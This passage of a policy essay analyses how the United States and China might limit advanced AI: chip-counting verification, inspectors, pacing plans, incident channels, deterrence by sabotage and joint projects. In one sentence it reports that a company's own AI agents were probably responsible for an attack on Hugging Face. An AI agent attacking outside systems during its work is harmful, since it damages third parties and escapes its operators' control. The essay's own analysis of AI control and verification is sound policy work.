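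Voluntary declarations wouldn't be enough because, as Scher and colleagues point out, Beijing and Washington would each assume the other was hiding chips. Monitoring only new chips wouldn't be enough either. Even if these soon made up most of the world's computing power, a hidden stock of old ones could still be used to train a dangerous model.

American export controls probably make it harder to count China's AI chips. Smugglers have reason to hide where their chips went, and Beijing might not want to admit having them, so an agreement might need an amnesty for smuggled chips. As China makes more of its own chips, American sales records will also cover a smaller share of what it has. But the controls leave China with fewer chips to hide, so for the next few years they could make verification easier or harder overall.

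### Letting inspectors in

Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to determine what the chips are doing, since the same chips can run an existing model for customers or train a new one. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuing physical access. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips might do some of the monitoring and make visits less frequent. They admit that remote methods are at an early stage, and Singer calls the science of verification "nascent".

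Both countries would strongly object to the visits, because a data centre may hold a company's most valuable models, its customers' data and military work. An American government that accuses Chinese companies of copying American models would not welcome Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. Engineers have designed devices that confirm a nuclear warhead is real without revealing how it works. A similar device for chips would only need to show that a site was running permitted models, but both sides would have to trust it.

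Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, independent experts with much the same access as a company's own employees. They would check both the company's finished models and how it trains them, and would report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. They would learn far more than someone counting chips, including whether a company was letting AI run its research. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

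Placing evaluators inside AI companies looks like a good way for American companies to reassure one another, but it is much weaker between countries. An evaluator at DeepSeek would see only what the Chinese government allowed DeepSeek to show, and could be expelled or arrested for seeing more. Chinese officials might have similar doubts about evaluators chosen by American companies. An agreement between the two countries would therefore still need evidence that doesn't depend on the host's goodwill, such as satellite images and chip records.

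### When better methods outrun the limits

Counting chips also works less well over time, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, because training methods become about three times as efficient each year. After four years at that rate, 16 unmonitored H100s could match the result of today's 10²⁴-operation training run in about nine days, instead of the two years they would need now. A single invention can also raise efficiency suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

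The governments could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong as well as difficult. They instead propose banning research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. They think perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough that governments could interview them and protect any whistleblowers. Inspectors would also allow only approved methods in medium-sized training runs, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done banned research.

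I-beams and chips can be photographed, but an idea can't.

The research ban is the hardest part of the draft to enforce. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb. A ban would remove that kind of clue, because every country's journals would stop publishing the banned research at the same time.

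Tracking researchers also helps less if AI does the research. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can do a large part of AI development, an agreement would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require more invasive inspections. They thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, when they wrote it. If Amodei is right about what has happened since, the plan may already need stricter rules.

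### What happens after a breach

The draft's first measure against countries that refuse to join is export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If one of those countries started work on superintelligence anyway, members would use diplomacy and economic sanctions, and then "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work. That phrase is broad enough to cover sabotage and perhaps bombing.

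None of this would work as well against the United States or China. Neither could force the other to comply, so the main penalty for cheating would be that the other side resumed building. This might be enough if inspectors found out in time. Suppose they discovered a secret Chinese project after six months. Even if it had moved as fast as the best American companies do now, the United States would be only about six months behind, roughly where Chinese developers are today. The project would probably move more slowly, because it would have fewer chips. The danger is much greater if AI can speed up its own development enough for a six-month lead to be decisive.

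A country could also throw out the inspectors and race openly. Scher and colleagues accept that this could happen quickly under their plan, because the chips would still exist. If the members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version because it is politically easier and lets people keep using existing AI.

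An agreement could collapse even if nobody cheated, because a false alarm about a secret project might be enough to make leaders abandon it and build superintelligence themselves. The draft acknowledges that leaders may have to weigh the risk of doing so against the risk of a secret project.

### Who decides, and when it ends

An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Other powerful states could join later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small enough to change the rules quickly. The halt would have no fixed end date. Conditions for lifting it might include several years of success in alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend), agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. A single, globally monitored project might then proceed cautiously.

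Scher and colleagues admit that their plan "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk". Governments would centralise AI infrastructure, monitor training and track scientists, and they could abuse all of these powers. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is worse because a private company, perhaps with government help, will probably build superintelligence first. If the superintelligence obeys its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research, and that narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries would reduce the danger of abuse.

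The comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near. Someone who thinks it is fifty years away would be accepting more surveillance now to prevent a tyranny that might never come. The extra surveillance powers would also matter more in democracies than in China, where the party can already monitor any scientist.

The hegemony charge applies to this plan too. Two countries would write rules for everybody and could punish those who refused them. Most governments would have about as little say as under Amodei's coalition. But the two countries would also have to restrain themselves, and neither could act without the other. While the halt lasted, the council would also have no superintelligence to help it impose its will. The draft gives the least detail about the final stage, where the risk of tyranny seems greatest because one project gets permission to build what nobody else may.

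### Pacing instead of halting

The milder proposals leave out most of these powers. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that AI company employees published in July 2026, calls for the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Center for American Progress observes that the letter doesn't define how pacing would work. Leaving that undefined is reasonable while nobody is sure what verification can do.

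The letter is good evidence that many people who build AI want the option of slowing down, but it provides little evidence about their Chinese counterparts. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signature list from 28 July, lists 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 elsewhere. The total had reached nearly 1,400 by mid-September.

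Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, of 12 September, sets out a more detailed plan in three steps, though he says they needn't happen strictly in order. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Then companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn a lot from them about how AI goes wrong.

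The essay also asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as quoted in Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Amodei wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. China would therefore limit its most advanced AI work while remaining short of chips. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

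Amodei has a reasonable defence, since verification is immature and a country with fewer chips can do less damage if it cheats. But if the controls stay in place whatever China does, signing gives China no better access to chips. Under the MIRI draft, export controls instead apply to countries outside the agreement, while members can get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which gives governments a reason to join.

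The United States might be able to begin slowing AI development without China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work by copying models, reading research and adopting proven methods. If American companies slow down, Chinese ones have less to follow. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that longer safety tests before release might not shrink it at all.

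If American progress fell to half its present speed and China's didn't change, a 7-month gap would close in 14 months. If Chinese progress also fell by a quarter, because there was less to copy, the gap would last 28 months. If American progress stopped completely, Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. ChinaTalk's estimate is therefore a good argument for starting to slow down before there is an agreement, but a long slowdown would still need one.

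### Whether a lead makes a deal more likely

Anthropic argues in one paper that talks with China go best when the United States is far ahead. Elsewhere in the paper, it claims only that a lead of 12 to 24 months would "augment efforts to engage with AI experts in China", which falls far short of a signed agreement with Beijing. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Lawfare, 2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal.

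Both sides of this dispute think American pressure is useful, and a simple bargaining model helps to show where they differ. Suppose an agreement would fix the American lead in AI at some number of months. To reduce the danger of losing control of AI, China would accept a lead 3 months longer than the one it expects without a deal, and the United States would accept one 3 months shorter. If both expect a 7-month lead without a deal, they can agree on any lead from 4 to 10 months. If both expect 24 months, the range is 21 to 27. The larger expected lead gets the United States better terms, but the range both countries would accept is 6 months wide in either case.

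The two governments will have no deal they can both accept if their forecasts of the US lead differ too much. For example, Washington might expect tight controls to stretch the lead to 24 months and so want to keep at least 21, while Beijing might expect its own chips to shrink the lead to 3 months and so accept no more than 6. Their forecasts may already differ in this way. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act soon, while China is investing heavily in its own chips.

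A threat of throttling could bring their expectations together. Suppose a deal would freeze the American lead at 7 months. Beijing refuses because it expects to be only 3 months behind without a deal. If it came to believe that throttling would leave it 12 months behind, it would accept a gap of up to 15 months. But Washington would then expect a 12-month lead too, and wouldn't settle for less than 9 months. A threat strong enough to persuade China also tempts the United States to carry it out instead of trading it for a deal. In this example, the deal works only if Americans fear losing control of AI enough to give up 5 months of their expected lead.

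The model leaves out how long second place would last, which is central to Salib's objection. Nuclear history supports him. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control that would have stopped it from building its own. In 1963 it signed the partial test ban, which left it free to catch up, although the United States had several times as many warheads. So a country that is behind may sign an agreement, but it has good reason to refuse one that would keep it behind permanently.

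Under the MIRI draft, equal limits would still leave the United States ahead, because American companies could keep using the models they already have while China couldn't train anything to match them. Scher and colleagues say their plan gives up the American technological lead, but it would do so only in the long run, since neither country could go on to build superintelligence. Unless the United States shared or retired its existing models, Beijing might see the halt as the permanent second place that it won't accept.

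Washington also needs a threat that Beijing believes. It could threaten to restrict trade in general, but China can retaliate. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, Trump backed down in the 2025 trade war after China retaliated effectively. NDTV adds that American weapons depend on Chinese rare earths and American data centres on Chinese components. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, estimates that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. He also thinks China depends more on the world economy than the United States depends on China, so the threat has some force, but it would be expensive to carry out.

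A threat to withhold chips is easier to carry out and to believe, though it will weaken as China makes its own chips. Beijing, which wants to build up its own industry, has already avoided buying some Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell. Washington would also have to convince Beijing that it would lift export controls if China complied. That is difficult because Congress is likely to add more controls and people such as Amodei want to keep them whatever China agrees to.

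The best way to make a deal easier to reach would be for both governments to take the danger more seriously. If each were willing to give up 12 months instead of 3, they could agree even when one expected a 24-month gap and the other expected 3. The Center for American Progress argues that this requires self-interest, not trust, because an out-of-control AI could threaten the Chinese Communist Party's rule, and the party probably worries most about one from an American company in a hurry. Singer expects that Beijing's opposition to pacing may soften once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If he is right, a longer American lead would delay when Chinese developers see those signs, a drawback Anthropic doesn't mention.

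## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI so far

Washington and Beijing have been discussing AI, on and off, since 2024, though sceptics of joint restraint often assume that China would refuse or cheat. The two governments have promised to talk, to warn each other about accidents and to keep people in charge of some military decisions, but neither has promised to limit what its AI can do.

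| Meeting | What the governments promised | Does it limit AI development? | Could anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, May 2024 | Nothing beyond the talks themselves | No | There is nothing to check |
| Peru, November 2024 | Humans, not AI, will control nuclear weapons | No, only one military use | Hardly, because launch systems are secret |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A dialogue between the two governments | No | Yes, by whether they meet |
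| Washington, September 2026 | The same dialogue, and a channel for AI incidents | No | Partly, if an unreported incident comes to light |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans will take part in military decisions, by Washington's account | No, only military uses | Hardly, because military software is secret too |

### Bad talks, then an easy promise

The Swiss talks followed a 2023 summit near San Francisco where Xi seemed serious about the dangers of AI. Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes and quickly lost them. The Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, says that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

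Sullivan thinks loss of control seemed abstract to Beijing because it cared more about using AI in its industries than about building artificial general intelligence (AGI). Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was so uninterested in AGI or so unaware of the risks. He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose a different goal. Better evidence of danger should make Beijing more willing to talk about safety if Sullivan is right, but if Remler is, Beijing may have understood the danger already and preferred to bargain over chips.

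In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Peru and agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The promise was probably easy to make, since few leaders want a machine that could start a nuclear war without them. Neither country can inspect the other's launch systems, but each has good reasons to keep the promise. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the agreement "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but he found little interest. According to The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, little more cooperation followed until 2026.

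### What Mythos changed

Both governments became more interested in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public because hackers could misuse it. In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials at first suspected American hype, or a pretext for denying them access. Later they worried that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, while Chinese telecoms and logistics networks stayed exposed. Lee thinks this gave Beijing a real incentive to support rules on misuse, cyberattacks and communication in a crisis.

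The May summit in Beijing produced vague results on AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 14 May that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit doesn't mention AI, though it lists 200 Boeing aircraft and renewed access for American beef. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Two months later the ministry still said only that China was "willing" to carry out what the leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026).

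Bessent's protocol might have been the most demanding promise, because to keep the strongest models from criminals, both governments would have to restrict who can download them, and Chinese companies give many of theirs away. Xinhua's full list of the September results, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), does not include the protocol.

### A channel for reporting accidents

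That list does include the dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", which the two leaders agreed to during Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House announced them on 25 September in almost the same words, but called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House also gave no starting date.

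In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). This could make both countries' models safer, but neither country would have to delay or withhold a model that failed a test. He also said the two sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

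The channel still needs a lot of work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and assign technical staff to the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally shutting down a hospital.

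An example with invented numbers shows why the domestic reports matter. In this example, an American AI system shuts down a Chinese hospital, and Beijing thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Washington ordered the attack. Beijing believes that Washington would report 90 percent of real accidents and pass off 30 percent of deliberate attacks as accidents. A report then lowers Beijing's suspicion to about 13 percent, while silence raises it to 75 percent. If Washington learns of only half of all accidents in time and Beijing knows this, a report lowers the suspicion only to 22 percent and silence raises it only to 35 percent. The danger arises when Beijing overestimates what Washington knows, because it may then treat Washington's silence as a sign of guilt when Washington is unaware of the accident.

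American officials could easily be unaware of what a company's AI systems have done, because the company itself doesn't always know. OpenAI's technical report dates the Hugging Face attack to 11–13 July 2026, but the company didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Past experience with hotlines between the two countries is also discouraging. After the US shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo is more hopeful that an AI channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but he thinks it will last only if both sides can protect the sensitive information they share.

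### Humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. This promise goes further than the one in Peru because it also covers conventional weapons. But neither government put it in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Global Times (2026) account of China's readout, Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, but the account includes nothing specific about armed forces and doesn't mention the dialogue session that was due in November.

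Bessent also described the promise in two ways. He first referred to "any military decisions", then said that AI shouldn't act alone in "major military actions". Under the second version, a drone could choose and attack a single target by itself as long as the attack wasn't considered major. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored.

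Even a clear rule might change little in a fast war. If an AI system proposes 600 targets an hour and one officer has to approve each one, the officer has six seconds per target. A human is involved in every decision but will mostly do what the machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine. The US has similar ambitions. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September.

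A breach would also be much harder to detect than a nuclear test in the atmosphere. Someone who examines the wreckage of a drone strike can't tell whether a person approved the strike. Each army could therefore suspect the other of removing people from its decisions and feel pressure to do the same.

### The limits China didn't agree to

The only AI development the US limited that month was China's. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, which had been legal. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, which compiles reports from The Straits Times and CNA, the rule requires licences for shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the US. It took effect on 19 November, the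 day Trump met Xi.

China's foreign ministry called the rule a typical case of economic coercion, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to HeadTopics' *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示*, a Japanese version of a CNN report. The most obvious countermeasure is to withhold rare earths. Xi still met Trump and didn't cancel any of the AI agreements, so chip controls evidently don't rule out such modest promises.

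The two governments also read their September agreement differently. It commits them to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Foreign Minister Wang Yi said fairness means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, part of a China Watch supplement in the Los Angeles Times that gives the Chinese official view. On that reading, the US has already agreed not to seek a dominant lead. Bessent clearly doesn't read it that way, since he told CNBC in November that "we must stay ahead".

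Neither government has much sympathy for slowing AI development. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September Beijing rejected Amodei's call to slow down, and Trump dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Amodei's plan would have kept chips from China, so Beijing's reaction is weak evidence of how it would respond to limits that applied equally to both countries.

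Trump has since softened a little. After Shenzhen he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but none that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also said that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and that "whoever wins SI wins". A guardrail on military use can fit with these statements, but a cap on capability would be much harder to reconcile with them.

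Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they will probably focus more on tariffs than on AI. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and they haven't yet settled planned tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Han Lin of The Asia Group, a consultancy, calls the summit the "last chance" for American companies that want something from Beijing, because the Democrats take over Congress in January. They have called for tighter controls on technology exports, so a deal that relaxed chip controls may then face more opposition in Washington.

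### Why both camps claim the record

Defenders of lead-seeking can point out that two and a half years of diplomacy have produced no limit on any model, chip or training run. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He thinks China is close enough to the US in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. Defenders can also point out that Beijing returned to the talks after an American company built something that frightened it, and kept talking while Washington tightened the chip controls. That seems to support Anthropic's claim that talks go best from a position of strength.

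But the US was also ahead in 2024, when the Chinese delegation brushed American concerns aside. Both governments changed their minds in 2026 because of new evidence of danger. The episode gives Anthropic a partial answer to the worry that a longer American lead would delay China in taking the risks seriously, since an American model was enough to alarm Chinese officials. However, Lee's account suggests that they mainly feared American hackers with better tools. A government with that fear might agree to rules against misuse and also hurry to build its own model like Mythos.

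Advocates of restraint can answer that we can infer little from the absence of limits, because there is no public sign that either government has offered any. Shortly before the May summit, Aalok Mehta of the think tank CSIS said that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers even for formal talks with China on governing AI. Within days the two governments had agreed to a dialogue, and within six months they had added the incident channel and the military promise, under an American president who dislikes regulation. Beijing and Washington can therefore agree on some things about AI, though nothing they have agreed to so far requires either to give up much.

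The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow probably did little to bring about the partial nuclear test ban, although advocates can also cite it as a precedent. The two governments agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963 and signed the ban less than two months later, but they had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958. Washington and Beijing are now preparing a hotline but have no comparable negotiations over limits on AI.

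Chips, the subject that spoiled the Swiss talks, are one obstacle to starting that negotiation. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* that discussing chips in separate meetings may create a better atmosphere. He is probably right for talks about accidents. But the most detailed plans for joint restraint depend on counting chips and inspecting the data centres that hold them, so two governments that wanted to limit AI development would have to discuss chips.

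## Deterrence, shared projects and other third options

Arrangements other than an agreement to hold back could also prevent dominance by either the United States or China. Each could threaten to wreck the other's most dangerous AI projects, or the two could stay so evenly matched that neither dominates. Several countries could build advanced AI together, or other countries could use their control over chips and markets to restrain both powers. Critics have such possibilities in mind when they accuse supporters of lead-seeking of posing a false binary, that is, of treating two outcomes as the only ones possible.

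The choice between authoritarian AI dominance and Western hegemony is a false binary only if governments can reach a third option that can last without turning back into dominance by one side. Listing possible options doesn't show this, because every one of them might soon collapse into such dominance. A few years would be long enough if governments could use that time to reach a more durable arrangement.

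A bad option can pass this test, as a stable world of several tyrannies would. So the test can show that Altman was wrong in 2024 to rule out a third option, but to defeat the sixth premise, a critic must also show that the third option is better than seeking the lead.

### Threatening to wreck a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, a country that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might escalate from covert tampering to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres.

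Governments could probably carry out this threat today. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the largest data centres give off too much heat to be hidden easily underground, and that security at most AI labs is lax. To avoid an accidental war, they want governments to discuss what would trigger an attack and to let each other verify how their data centres are used. The original proposal also favours putting data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

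Losing a data centre is much less frightening than losing a city. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case, in which a first strike is worth trying only if the prize is bigger than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) ÷ *π*

where *π* is the chance of destroying the rival's weapons before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of the attack. If *π* is 10 percent, *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, the prize has to be worth more than 9,100. The same formula shows how weak the threat of sabotage is by comparison. A country whose AI project fails loses the project and little else, so *D* is close to zero. If the project costs 10 and has a 10 percent chance of escaping sabotage, it is worth trying for any prize above 100.

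Researchers at RAND made this objection, arguing that a country loses about as much by giving up an AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to give up. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even when it fails to deter. The attacks themselves slow the project, and a government that spends heavily on protecting its data centres has less to spend on research and reveals its intentions. They hope this will give governments "some years" to move to a system with better verification. *Against racing to AGI* also predicts that deterrence would slow AI development without stopping it permanently, and warns that if companies learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left.

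MAIM also needs a red line that everybody can recognise. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that successful deterrence depends on a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and that the original proposal doesn't meet these conditions. Wildeford makes a similar criticism in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research. They add that vague lines can work too, since American generals have never specified exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. But everybody would notice a blackout, while fully autonomous research would be harder to recognise. AI already does part of the research at American companies, so a Chinese spy would have to judge when the remaining people no longer mattered to the work.

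Even good spies could misjudge a rival's progress toward superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an example in which China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and Washington attacks because it mistakes this for a rush to superintelligence. A government could also make the opposite mistake, watching the chips and missing a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, though they had been following Chinese AI for years. If both governments know that such mistakes are likely, each may decide to strike before the other does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

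Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This defends their advice well, since talking about red lines is safer than not talking about them, but it doesn't show that the arrangement would be stable.

### Several powers, none on top

In a balance of power, rival blocs have AI good enough to defend themselves, and none can overpower the rest. This is roughly the situation now, with Chinese models some months behind American ones. It could continue without anybody planning it. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) lists "not much" among the things that could happen after somebody builds AGI. In that scenario, bottlenecks slow further progress and competitors soon catch up.

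Governments could also make the balance more stable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) call for the United States to build defences and AI infrastructure that could survive whatever its rivals' AI makes possible. Their plan isn't meant to win the race or to slow it. It draws on the Cold War, when each superpower put missiles in submarines so that a surprise attack couldn't disarm it, which gave each side less reason to panic. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds mutual restraint and reassurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

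A country leading in AI might reassure others by limiting what its AI can do to them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern a model's behaviour, and using hardware to block certain capabilities. These limits would be much more reassuring if other countries could verify them.

One of Amodei's two objections to relying on a balance is that a country might gain a runaway lead, leaving others without AI good enough to defend themselves. The balance would probably then fail, though nuclear weapons might still prevent outright conquest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect these weapons in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

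Amodei also objects that even if the balance held, it could be terrible, because it might leave the world divided into autocratic spheres that nobody inside could overthrow, like the three superstates in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

Someone who prefers a balance can reply that several tyrannies are still less likely to be permanent than one. Suppose any such regime has a 0.5 percent chance each year of collapsing or reforming. A single world government then has a 61 percent chance of lasting a century. If there are three regimes and their chances are independent, the chance that all three last that long is only 22 percent. Separate regimes also face pressure from their neighbours, which a world government would not. Many East Germans watched West German television, and Soviet leaders attempted reform in the 1980s partly because they could see their economy falling behind.

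The chances wouldn't be fully independent, because all three regimes would use similar technology. A country that freed itself might also relapse, or its neighbours might conquer it. Rivalry also gives rulers an excuse for repression, as in Orwell's novel, and could end in nuclear war, which would be less likely under a single world government. So the reply is probably right that a divided world would leave more chance of escape, but people might suffer just as much while they waited.

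Amodei also assumes that the democracies in the balance of power become autocracies. If they don't, the people most likely to live under AI-enabled tyranny are those in China and other autocracies. An American lead by itself would probably do little to help them. His objection is therefore stronger as a warning about what democracies might do at home than as a reason to prefer seeking a lead.

### A project with many owners

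Governments could avoid a contest over advanced AI by building it together. People often suggest CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries fund jointly, as a model. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide satellite communications system, is a better model because AGI would be mainly a commercial technology. Intelsat began in 1964 with an American company, Comsat, holding 61 percent of the votes. Under the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40 percent. The dominant member therefore gave up its majority, though a satellite network couldn't have helped it conquer the others.

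The philosopher William MacAskill drafts a treaty along these lines in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He presents it as work in progress and isn't confident about the details. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. Members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times bigger than they would otherwise be. This would speed up AI, which MacAskill accepts because a project far ahead of everyone else could pause at dangerous moments without losing its lead.

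The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, which determines votes, so it could decide most questions alone. The other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders, so any four of the smaller founders could block such a decision.

MacAskill also wants protection against an American takeover of the project. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them without six founders' consent. This is better than a promise to share, because the partners would have some control before the United States won. It might still fail, because half of the data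 centres would be on American soil, and somebody could copy a model while it is unlocked to run.

MacAskill admits that his plan lets the United States entrench its dominance in AI through a monopoly it largely controls. He thinks the realistic alternative is American domination with fewer limits. He may be right, but the plan is still a restrained form of American dominance, which makes it a poor example of a third option.

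Beijing would probably see it that way too. A country that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a share of the 10 percent of equity that the treaty reserves for all such countries. Half of that equity would be divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, China, with about 17 percent of the world's people, would receive about 0.9 percent of the project's equity. It could buy more, but hardly enough to protect itself. Under the logic of MAIM, China would have strong reason to threaten to sabotage the project.

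Ryan would rather start at the United Nations, with institutions built for rivals as well as friends, like the nuclear inspection system. This would treat China more fairly. MacAskill considers a UN-led project more legitimate but less feasible, partly because the Security Council often deadlocks.

### The countries in between

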